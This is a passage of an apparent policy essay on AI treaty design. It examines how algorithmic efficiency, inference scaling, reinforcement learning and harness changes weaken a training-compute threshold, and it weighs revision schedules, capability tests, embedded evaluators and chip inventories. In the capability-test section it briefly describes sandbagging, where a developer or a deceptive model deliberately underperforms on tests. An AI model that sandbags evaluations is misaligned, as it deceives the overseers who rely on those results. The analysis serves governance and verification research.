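Nobody inspects the code below 10^22 FLOP, which leaves a gap large enough for the published experiments behind every innovation in the table above. Better data would also be hard to police, because although inspectors may examine a developer's data, they would have to decide whether a cleverly chosen set of ordinary web pages counts as an unapproved method.

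### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary because capability rises with both compute and methods, and a treaty that limits only one leaves the other unrestricted.

Forethought disputes how necessary it is. If most past gains came from methods that help most in large runs, then a cap on the size of runs would already prevent much of the improvement, and the draft's assumed threefold yearly fall in the compute needed would be too fast for a world with a cap. This is a fair criticism of the draft's arithmetic. But it rests on the same extrapolation from small models, and it gives little reason to think a cap would slow improvements in data, which occurred even at very small scale. Forethought also accepts that future methods may not resemble past ones.

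As evidence that the plan is feasible, Scher and colleagues cite states' experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. The comparison makes the plan look more feasible than it is. A nuclear weapons programme needs fissile material and large plants that inspectors can find, while much of the research in Barnett's sample needed only a few computers. A government could hide a dozen researchers more easily than an enrichment plant. A better argument is that few people have the skills to do this research, but that argument would be much weaker once AI systems could do the work.

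The restrictions would mean losing useful AI, though the draft's exceptions for particular products would preserve some of it. Scher and colleagues hope that the effects outside AI would be negligible, but they admit that the restrictions within AI might have to be broad. Limiting the loss would be hard because a more efficient way of training a model to read medical scans may also work for a language model. The technical body would therefore have to refuse some research intended for harmless uses.

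Restricting research also puts freedom of inquiry at risk. A government with the power to interview researchers and forbid topics could use it against critics or competitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that superintelligence would put far more power into far fewer hands, that the United States already restricts the publication of some nuclear research, and that narrow powers and international oversight would reduce the risk. They also argue that without limits on research, states would eventually have to monitor people's own computers, which they consider worse. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is close will find the arguments about concentrated power and monitoring personal computers much less persuasive.

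### A breach that leaves no count

Under a compute limit alone, a state defects by exceeding an agreed number of operations. If the treaty restricts research too, a state can also defect by secretly discovering a more efficient training method. A method ten times as efficient would threaten a rival just as much as a run over the limit, and finding it may take too few operations for anyone to notice.

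The approved list partly solves this problem by making the use of an unlisted method the violation. Both governments can then compare the same code with the same list. They may still disagree over whether a modified version of a listed method counts as new, and settling that takes technical judgement, whereas checking a FLOP limit takes only arithmetic. The check also covers only runs that a developer has declared.

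When a state suspects another of research that has not yet led to a declared run, its evidence will usually be what someone said or wrote. Nobody has measured how often such evidence would lead to a false accusation. An accused state would also have trouble clearing itself. An operator can show that it used 99 per cent of its chip-hours for permitted work, but a laboratory cannot account for its ideas in the same way because there is no total to count them against.

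The treaty would also have to cover accidental discoveries, since someone working on a permitted project might find a general efficiency improvement. If the discovery itself were a breach, a state could violate the treaty unintentionally. Requiring states to report the method and not use it would be fairer, but reporting it would reveal the method to the other side.

A state also cannot undo a discovery, because its researchers will still know what they learned after it stops a forbidden run and deletes the weights. A state could keep a better method unused for years, doing nothing that a FLOP count would register, until it decided to leave the treaty and train a model.

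## Capability gained after pre-training and during use

A state could stop all large training runs and all research into better methods, and still get more capability from its existing models by using more computation each time it ran them. This bears on the third premise behind a FLOP trigger, that runs above the limit tend to produce the capability the parties fear and runs below it do not. If a rival can reach that capability by running a permitted model at length on enough chips, it can do so without crossing the threshold.

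### How a finished model does more

A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token, so inference-time compute rises with the number of tokens. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, generate many more tokens before they answer and can correct mistakes along the way. Longer reasoning helped earlier models much less. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes the change to reinforcement learning, which made models better at using the extra tokens.

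Another approach is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a checker recognises every correct answer, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent with 100 attempts and more than 99 per cent with 500. Making use of that success requires a checker that can identify it. A program can check a formal proof or run tests on computer code, but it can't easily tell whether a new drug will work. In a simplified mathematical model, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra attempts beat extra training when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, and that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

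Developers can also surround a model with tools, such as search, a memory for notes or a computer for running code. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* gives the example of an AI agent for cyberattacks. The surrounding software helps the agent recognise vulnerabilities, and extra inference lets it scan many databases and test many exploits.

Finally, the owner can run more copies. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, twice as many copies produce twice the output. No single copy becomes more capable, but a rival might fear a million adequate AI researchers as much as a few excellent ones.

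### The exchange between training and inference

Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives an early estimate of how much inference can replace training. It covers several techniques that shift computation from one to the other. The rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that each technique can reduce one kind of compute about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Villalobos and Atkinson warn that techniques and tasks vary too much for a precise general figure.

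Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, turned such estimates into a formula. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writes it in orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to:

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the normal inference on a task, the formula gives the equivalent of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training, which Ord rounds up to 10^27 in his own example. The exponent is uncertain. The studies he cites imply a value between 0.5 and 1, so the same increase in inference could be equivalent to a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold increase in training.

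More recent data give a similar rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published test results and was produced during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Models at one level of training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14.

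Even the factor of 14 probably overstates the increase in operations. A model trained with a tenth of the compute usually has fewer parameters, so it uses fewer operations per token. If its developer had reduced parameters and data by the same factor, the model would have about a third as many parameters, and 14 times the tokens would take only four or five times the operations.

Substituting inference compute for training compute is most attractive to someone with a few important questions. A company that increased inference for every customer would soon find the cost prohibitive. Training a model of 90 billion parameters on 1.85 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, and generating a 1,000-token answer from it takes 1.8 × 10^14. If a state used 10,000 times as much compute on one question, divided among many attempts, the total would be 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. A single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation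 could perform that in 75 minutes, though chips generating text usually run less efficiently. The state could process more than half a million questions this way before using as much compute as it took to train the model.

According to Epoch AI, inference compute can substitute for training compute only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. ARC Prize notes in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that scores typically level off as thinking time rises. Ruiloba Portilla found such a plateau among models from every half-year he examined, although on most tests newer models could use more tokens before reaching it. The range is much larger for tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, where a developer may be able to make productive use of a million times more inference by generating candidates until one passes.

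Developers can also train a model with heavy use in mind. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) tested over 100 models and found that a developer who plans to sample many answers should train a smaller model on more data than usual. Halving the parameters and doubling the data leaves training compute, estimated as 6 × N × D, unchanged but halves the compute needed to generate each token. A state bound by a fixed training limit would have good reason to train its models this way.

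### GPT-6 Astra on games and open problems

A finished model's score can jump for reasons other than more inference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's flagship model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, on the day its release began in September 2026. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game.

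In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, so Astra could build on earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
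| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost less than the one that scored 62.7, and with the adapter Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort switched off. The gain therefore came from better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with a sixth of the output tokens. The harness ARC Prize used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

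Even within the Standard harness, the results don't measure the effect of extra spending, because raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score while the cost fell by about a third. The ARC results do show that a change of software raised a model's score by more than half. That is harder for a treaty to deal with, since the change would not have counted towards a limit on either training or inference. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, though, so the gain could be much smaller on less well-defined work.

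The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark provides more direct evidence about spending. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program checks it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a run in which each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, and four other leading models solved none.

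Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying software, and it solved three more problems, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, roughly eleven times the cost of the benchmark run, which had solved two problems for about $20,000. Solutions to the three additional problems cost $363 to $1,384 each. Another 172 attempts on 56 other problems produced no solutions.

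Adamczewski and Bloom conclude in *FrontierMath Erdős* that "spending more finds more". This is probably right, but they changed the software and the number of attempts along with the budget, and they call for a systematic test. The comparison is also less clear because their system counted Astra's usage at about half its true price, so attempts that failed at the nominal $300 limit had spent $545 to $572. One of the three additional solutions came from the benchmark run itself, at a true cost of $405, and they excluded it from the score.

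Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This count does not separate the effect of better models from that of higher spending.

### Training that consists largely of inference

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to tell which operations count as training, because chips generate a model's attempts at a task in the same way as they generate its answers to customers, and only the later weight updates look different.

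The share of inference depends on how many attempts the developer discards. If the developer generates k attempts of equal length for each one it trains on, the usual two operations per parameter for generating a token and six for training on it give:

share of operations spent on inference = 2k ÷ (2k + 6)

Inference makes up a quarter of the operations when k is 1, half when k is 3 and 80 per cent when k is 12. Its share was also about 80 per cent in INTELLECT-2, the public run in which the machines generating attempts used four times the compute of those updating the model.

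*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, and puts the post-training at about 10^26 FLOP. If four-fifths of that went into generating attempts at problems, only 2 × 10^25 FLOP went into updating the weights. Under a treaty that counted only the updates, a developer could do five times as much reinforcement learning before it reached a limit of 10^26 FLOP. It could do even more by generating more attempts and training on a smaller share of them.

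Counting the attempts closes this gap but extends the rule to ordinary inference. Suppose a company answers programmers' questions, saves the answers that pass automatic tests, and trains a model on them six months later. A monitor who could perfectly classify what chips are doing would still miss this, because the original work was inference at the time and became part of a training run only when the company reused the answers.

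Repeating the process could turn a large amount of inference into lasting skill. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. For each move, a neural network guided a search, which ran the network thousands of times and chose better moves than the network could alone. The developers trained the network to predict the search's results, ran a new search with the improved network, and repeated the cycle. The final version had a rating of 5,185 with search, well above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without search, the network still rated 3,055, about professional level.

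Nobody knows whether the method works as well for language models. Ord wrote in October 2025 that the lack of a successful example so far "should give pause". Ruiloba Portilla found only circumstantial evidence. Developers are building smaller models that are cheaper to run. He also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of tests fell by a median of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by a weighted average that excludes one outlier. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data in bulk. If the method did work, a treaty that counted only the computation used to update weights would miss most of the computation behind the new capability.

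### Whether inference defeats a training threshold

Ord argues that a training-compute threshold no longer identifies the potentially dangerous models once heavy inference lets a model below it perform like one above it. Counting inference compute towards the threshold would not easily fix this. The existing framework aims, in Ord's words, "to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", but the same weights would then fall above or below the threshold depending on who was using them and for what.

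Early in 2025, Ord thought that the growing use of inference compute threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. By October he wrote only that it complicates thresholds, and he no longer saw it as a sufficient reason to abandon them. He conceded that the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with large amounts of compute, since they benefit from inference compute too.

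Ruiloba Portilla's data support that concession. On the tests he examined, models with more training compute generally scored higher at any given number of inference tokens. He also compared two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one used nine times the training compute, and on a test of scientific programming it gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On another test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. He estimated each gain from only two settings of reasoning effort, and his analysis excludes repeated attempts, the form of inference that works best where answers are easy to check.

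His findings show that a training limit still restricts the best performance a state can reach. That helps a state that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it helps less if the parties fear a particular capability, such as breaking into protected computer networks, because a smaller model that can do this is a threat even if a larger one would do it more cheaply. The treaty could allow for this by setting a lower limit. By Ord's formula, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about a 25-fold increase in training, so a limit meant to exclude what a run of 10^26 FLOP can do would have to be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

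The threat may also be limited because heavy inference requires many chips. Ord points out that if each task takes a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many copies. A state that could have run a million AI researchers could run only 10,000 unless it built more data centres, which inspectors could find and count. But running only a few valuable tasks takes few chips, and inference can be spread across several sites. Ord expects heavy inference to make monitoring large data centres less informative.

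High costs would also slow the spread of a new capability. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give governments some time to study them. Cost is a much better safeguard against private misuse than against a government, which could easily afford the $220,000 that Epoch AI spent on mathematics. If prices for a given score really fall by a factor of 27 to 73 a year, cost wouldn't hold back private groups for long either. Ord adds in his revised paper that some misuse could become easier, since more models would be good enough for someone who needs help with only a few tasks, such as acquiring a biological weapon.

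The third premise is therefore weakest for narrow tasks whose answers a program can check, such as finding flaws in software. It is stronger for work that needs many copies of a model, or that is too hard for a small model however long it runs.

### A ceiling on post-training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models. This is about a thousandth of Ord's figure for Grok 4's post-training, so the treaty would rule out reinforcement learning on that scale.

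A training-compute threshold that counts reinforcement learning might be effective, because reinforcement learning seems to need a great deal of compute. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included charts of the model's scores on a mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord infers that scores rise about half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives two reasons for caution about this conclusion: the charts have few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis.

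The ceiling would barely affect most people who adapt models. With 10^23 FLOP, a hospital or a publisher could train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 170 billion tokens, far more text than most organisations own. Ordinary users, though, would lose the improvements in reasoning and programming that they now get from new versions of existing models. The ceiling could also delay safety work if correcting a dangerous tendency required a lot of further training, so the treaty would need a way to approve exceptions.

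The ceiling would not affect models that could already reason at length when the treaty was signed, so their owners could keep using more compute for inference and improving the software around them. The ceiling would also be hard to enforce from a distance, because 100 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in 29 days.

Ord considers a different rule, which would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and also those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if post-training had prepared them for heavy inference. This rule would cover the reasoning models directly, but it would be less clear. Inspectors would have to decide whether post-training had prepared a model for heavy inference, and rival governments could easily disagree.

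### Limits on inference capacity

States could instead limit how much inference a country performs. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that governments need rules for inference as well as training. But it finds that people who design technical controls and people who write policy have worked largely without reference to each other, so negotiators would have little existing work to copy.

A limit on a country's total computing capacity would restrain threats that depend on widespread use of a model much more than those that depend on solving a few hard problems. At 40 per cent utilisation, a million H100s could generate about 2.2 million 1,000-token answers a second from the 90-billion-parameter model described above. If the government wanted to spend 10,000 times the normal inference compute on each of 1,000 secret problems, the same chips could finish in about five seconds. Halving the number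 of chips would halve the service available to everyone else and delay the secret project by about five seconds.

Such a limit would be more useful against a very large AI workforce, because the number of copies depends directly on the number of chips. Ordinary users would face higher prices, queues and shorter answers. According to Ord, OpenAI already charges ten times as much for the versions that use the most inference, so in a shortage the customers with the most money would probably keep the best service. The disruption would grow as people came to rely on AI agents that work for hours at a time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in capacity for agentic inference at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

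A limit on the computation spent on each task would restrict the concentrated use that a national total misses, without affecting short conversations. But long tasks are often legitimate. One of Astra's disproofs took 84 hours, and a company might leave an agent to repair its software over a weekend. These users would need a licence or have to accept weaker results. Anyone could try to evade the rule by dividing a task among several accounts, so providers would have to verify customers' identities and link their requests, which would considerably reduce customers' privacy. Ord expects checks on customers to become less effective as more companies are able to supply inference.

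Neither kind of limit works unless inspectors know where the models are running. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main difficulty in monitoring inference, and suggest securing the weights so that they cannot leave a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. They also recommend early work on chips that can perform inference but not training, which would help enforce a training limit without restricting use. Securing the weights would not help with models that developers have already published, because a government could run them indefinitely at a site that inspectors have no reason to visit.

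## Changing the threshold and adding other tests

A training limit of 10^26 FLOP rules out fewer capabilities as methods improve, and owners of trained models can get more capability from them by using more compute at inference, without approaching the limit. Negotiators who still want a compute threshold can change it over time or treat crossing it as one of several pieces of evidence of a breach.

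### A limit that falls on a schedule

The simplest way to allow for better methods is to write regular cuts into the treaty:

L(t) = L0 / g^t

Here L0 is the limit at signature, t is the number of years since, and g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If L0 is 10^26 FLOP and g is 10, the limit is 10^25 after one year and 10^24 after two. If the parties have chosen g correctly, a run at the limit always produces about the same capability.

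A single large cut each year would encourage states to train just before it. Quarterly cuts of 44 per cent would produce the same tenfold reduction over the year. The treaty would also have to say which limit applies to a run that is under way when a cut takes effect. The clearest choice is the limit in force when the run began, but a state could then start a very long run early, so the treaty would also need to set a maximum duration.

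The main difficulty is that the parties have to agree on g in advance, but published estimates range from about 3 to 60. If the treaty assumes a rate of h and the true rate is g, the effective compute of a run at the limit changes by a factor of (g/h)^t after t years. The table gives this factor after two years.

| Rate in the treaty | True rate 3 | True rate 10 | True rate 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
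| 3 | 1 | 11 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1 |

If the parties lower the threshold on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, and it actually improves tenfold, a run at the legal limit after two years will be equivalent to a run at signature that used 11 times the original limit. If they make the opposite mistake, the limit after two years will be 11 times stricter than they intended. A government that fears superintelligence would prefer the second mistake, although the stricter limit would forbid harmless work sooner.

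If the limit started at 10^26 FLOP and fell tenfold each year, the open research project Marin would be barred from repeating its run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP about 19 months after signature. The limit would next affect specialised scientific models. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology, such as those that predict protein shapes, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. After four years the limit would be 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in 18 days, so inspectors would be looking for clusters that fit in an ordinary office.

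The parties could respond to both problems by setting a floor, such as 10^24 FLOP, and licensing narrow scientific models separately. The threshold would then stop falling before enforcement became hopeless, but further efficiency gains would weaken the limit again once it reached the floor. Heim and Koessler also argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall, because societies may get better at defending themselves against capable models. This is a good argument about cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models, but it doesn't help a state whose main fear is that its rival will get ahead.

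### Letting a technical body revise the number

The parties could have experts revise the limit as evidence comes in, instead of guessing g a decade in advance. The European Commission has a similar power to amend the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission had not changed the figure of 10^25 by July 2026.

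Article 51(3) of the Act refers to keeping the thresholds in line with "the state of the art", and Heim and Koessler interpret the law as aimed at whichever models are the most advanced at the time. On that reading, the Commission should raise the threshold as the largest models grow. Cheaper chips may be another reason to raise it, since they let small companies reach it without making a training run of a given size any more dangerous. A treaty body, by contrast, would usually have to lower its limit, against the wishes of at least some of the companies and governments affected.

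It would also have less authority. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the parties to its draft treaty could modify the thresholds as needed. But if a cut needed the Executive Council's approval, either the United States or China could block it. Extending the technical body's emergency power over restricted research to the compute limit would achieve little, because changes made under that power lapse after 30 days without the Council's consent, so a state that opposed a cut could wait for it to lapse.

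Domestic law suggests a better arrangement. Pistillo and colleagues warn that slow updating has made some legal definitions of new technologies useless or even counterproductive. They describe an American procedure in which a new rule takes effect before the public comments on it. They also cite a study which found that US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval. A treaty could combine these features by having the technical body publish a new limit every six months, which would apply immediately unless both leading states rejected it. Neither state could then block a cut in the limit alone, as it can under the usual procedure.

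The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows its parties to tighten agreed limits by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. That works among many states, but in a treaty between two rivals neither can outvote the other, so the outcome depends on what happens by default when they disagree.

Governments may refuse to let a few experts decide how much AI training their countries can do. The treaty could meet this objection by giving the experts a narrow method. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose running a broad set of capability tests and lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score using less compute than earlier models needed. They would add a substantial safety margin because current tests are imprecise. The experts would have less to decide under this method, but they could consider only models they were able to test.

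### Pegging the limit to other models

The United States briefly had a rule whose threshold could rise without any new decision, as better open-weight models were released. On 13 January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on exports of advanced chips and of the weights of certain closed models in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*. The controls on weights began at 10^26 training operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that they did not cover models whose weights were already widely available, or closed models less powerful than the best of those open models, even if training had used more than 10^26 operations.

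ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the comparison as one of training operations, so the threshold would "float upwards" as developers published larger models. Presumably the reasoning was that guarding a closed model has little point when anyone can download a better one. In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, so the peg was never tested in practice. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists the rule as defunct.

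A peg of this kind makes sense for export controls, but in a treaty it would let a company in a non-member country raise the limit for everyone by publishing a larger model. Heim and Koessler mention another option for domestic law, tying the threshold to the largest model in existence. In a treaty, that would reward cheating, because a state that broke the limit would also raise it.

A peg could lower the limit over time if the parties chose a reference model at signature and set the limit at the least compute that any published model had since needed to match its performance. They would not have to agree on g. But the limit could fall suddenly. If Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had been the reference, the release of Qwen3-30B-A3B would have cut the limit by a factor of 11 in seven months, and developers without larger models to distil from could not have matched that efficiency. Companies could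 also stop publishing their most efficient models to avoid a cut.

Pistillo and colleagues discuss a related proposal to state the threshold in the effective compute of a particular year, much as economists state prices in the money of a particular year. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency", the number of operations allowed would fall automatically as algorithms improved. But researchers have no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and the result depends on which measure of performance they choose. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now, and warn that publishing the figures could reveal a company's algorithmic progress.

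### The limits on exporting computers

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) examines how a legal rule can become ineffective when the measurable quantity it relies on no longer serves the rule's purpose, and includes compute thresholds among its examples. This happened to an earlier US limit on computing. From the early 1990s, the United States required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, because governments can use them to design weapons and simulate nuclear explosions. It rated each machine by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), rather than by the total work done.

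The table gives the speed above which exporters needed a licence to supply civilian buyers in those countries, and the date the government set or announced each limit.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, about doubling each year. Computers improved so quickly that ordinary products soon reached the old figures. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

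Like faster chips, clusters of computers weakened the limit, which applied to each machine separately. By the late 1990s, universities were linking cheap computers to work together on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by the General Accounting Office for Congress, found that clusters made of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS while the limit stood at 28,000. The fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about 20 of them had that combined speed. GAO cited a warning from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to operate than to build, but that people in China and India had the expertise.

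GAO called the whole system ineffective. It also found the unit, MTOPS, outdated because it depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not measure how fast data moved through the machine. Experts meeting in 1997 had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. A Commerce Department committee examined three replacement measures, but none would have solved the problem of clusters.

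The government based the new limits largely on which computers would soon be widely available. In August 2000 it expected a machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, and it set the limit at 28,000. Its justification to Congress discussed 22 military uses of such computers, although an official study had identified 172 at speeds up to that limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also criticized the increase to 190,000, which followed a request from an industry group. The government had named ten companies that would soon sell machines of about that speed, but only one was making them.

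Officials also disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department told GAO that clusters made effective control impossible, but a 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. Other countries objected to how the United States made changes. Japan had agreed to coordinate its supercomputer exports with the United States, and it protested when the United States raised the shared limit to 2,000 MTOPS by itself in 1993. Japan raised its own limit only to 1,500 MTOPS. In 2002, the United States again acted alone, without waiting for consensus among the 33 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. Those states adopted a new measure of computer speed in December 2005.

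A training-compute treaty would avoid part of this failure. It would limit the total operations used to produce a set of weights, however many machines did the work, so a cluster could help a state hide a run but would not make it legal. But keeping the limit up to date would be harder than it was for the American government, which could respond to each technical advance by raising its limit. That pleased exporters and spared officials from policing ordinary computers. A treaty limit would have to fall as technology advanced, so each revision would impose new costs on companies and require inspectors to find smaller sites.

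### Bargaining over hidden efficiency

The parties would also have to agree on how much methods had improved at each revision, although each party would know much more about its own methods than about its rival's.

Suppose state A's training methods are three times as efficient as state B's, and both train models at a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would find the same number of operations in both countries, but A would get as much effective compute as B would from 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the capability that worries both states takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP with B's methods, only A can reach it legally.

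To keep A from reaching that capability, the parties would have to set the limit below about 6.7 × 10^25. But B doesn't know how good A's methods are, and A has reason to understate them, because admitting its lead would lower the limit and might help B discover the methods. B would learn little from a denial, since A would deny having a lead whether or not it had one. B could demand a lower limit anyway, but it would lose a third of its own allowance and might be wrong about A.

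Separate limits would be fairer in principle. Limiting A to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and B to 10^26 would give them equal effective compute. However, each government would then benefit from claiming that its researchers were behind. At home, A would also have to defend a treaty that allowed its rival three times as much training compute.

Each regular review would reopen this bargain. The state with better methods would gain by delaying each cut, and the other might threaten to leave the treaty. Either could also demand a concession on an unrelated issue, such as trade, in return for its consent.

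This makes an automatic schedule more attractive, even if its rate is wrong. When the treaty is signed, neither side knows who will have the better methods in three years, so both can accept a rule that might later hurt them. The schedule would still favour whichever state pulled ahead, but that state could not veto the next cut. Because a fixed schedule may be badly wrong and reviews may never produce a decision, the best compromise is probably a slow automatic schedule that a technical body can speed up unless both leading states object.

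A ban on research could make later reviews easier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that if progress in methods and data had effectively stopped, scaling laws might allow reliable predictions of what a training run would produce. But the parties would first need confidence that neither side was continuing the research in secret.

### Triggers that use other evidence

A capability test more directly measures what the parties fear. They could agree, for example, that any model able to carry out a specified cyberattack without help is a breach, however little compute its training took. Better training methods would not make this test obsolete.

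Tests can't be run before a model exists, but inspectors can examine unfinished copies during training. Passing a well-designed test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but failing it is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's answers. A developer can also deliberately make a model underperform, and a deceptive model might do so on its own. Researchers call this sandbagging. Even without deception, a score can depend heavily on the software around the model, as GPT-6 Astra's did on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

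The parties can allow for this by counting a pass as evidence of a breach but not letting a failure excuse a run above the compute limit. False accusations would be rare, provided that the test questions stayed secret and the pass mark was high. The test would still miss any model that a state kept hidden.

Evaluators who work inside laboratories would be harder to mislead than visitors who come to run a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same, according to ANI. These commitments are voluntary, but a treaty could require something similar. Evaluators with enough access would reveal more about hidden efficiency than any other source of evidence, because they could follow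 a run from its planning, compare the developer's records with its work, and notice when a new method greatly reduced the compute needed.

That access is also the main objection, because the people a government admits could carry its best methods to a rival. Neutral evaluators could reduce the risk by reporting only agreed facts, such as whether a run had used an unlisted method or a model had passed a forbidden test. The rival would then have to trust the evaluators, and it might worry that after years in one laboratory they would be reluctant to accuse their hosts. It would help to rotate the evaluators and let each side approve them. But they could observe only the laboratories that admitted them, so a state that wanted to cheat would do the work elsewhere.

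An inventory of chips could help inspectors find an undeclared site. If every party has to declare its AI chips and their locations, an undeclared cluster is a violation whatever its owner was computing, so inspectors don't need to distinguish training from inference or decide which operations count. They may also find the cluster before a run has finished, when the other parties can still respond.

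No inventory is perfect, though, because owners lose chips, scrap them and misrecord them. Epoch AI estimates that there are about 20 million AI chips worldwide, so an error of 0.1 per cent would leave 20,000 unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 146 days. Treating every missing chip as a breach would produce constant accusations, but tolerating 20,000 missing chips would leave room for a forbidden training run. A more sensible treaty would treat scattered errors as paperwork problems and find a breach only when a cluster was undeclared or a large group of chips disappeared together. An inventory also does not show how a state uses its declared chips, so it can support a compute limit but not replace it.

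### A trigger in stages

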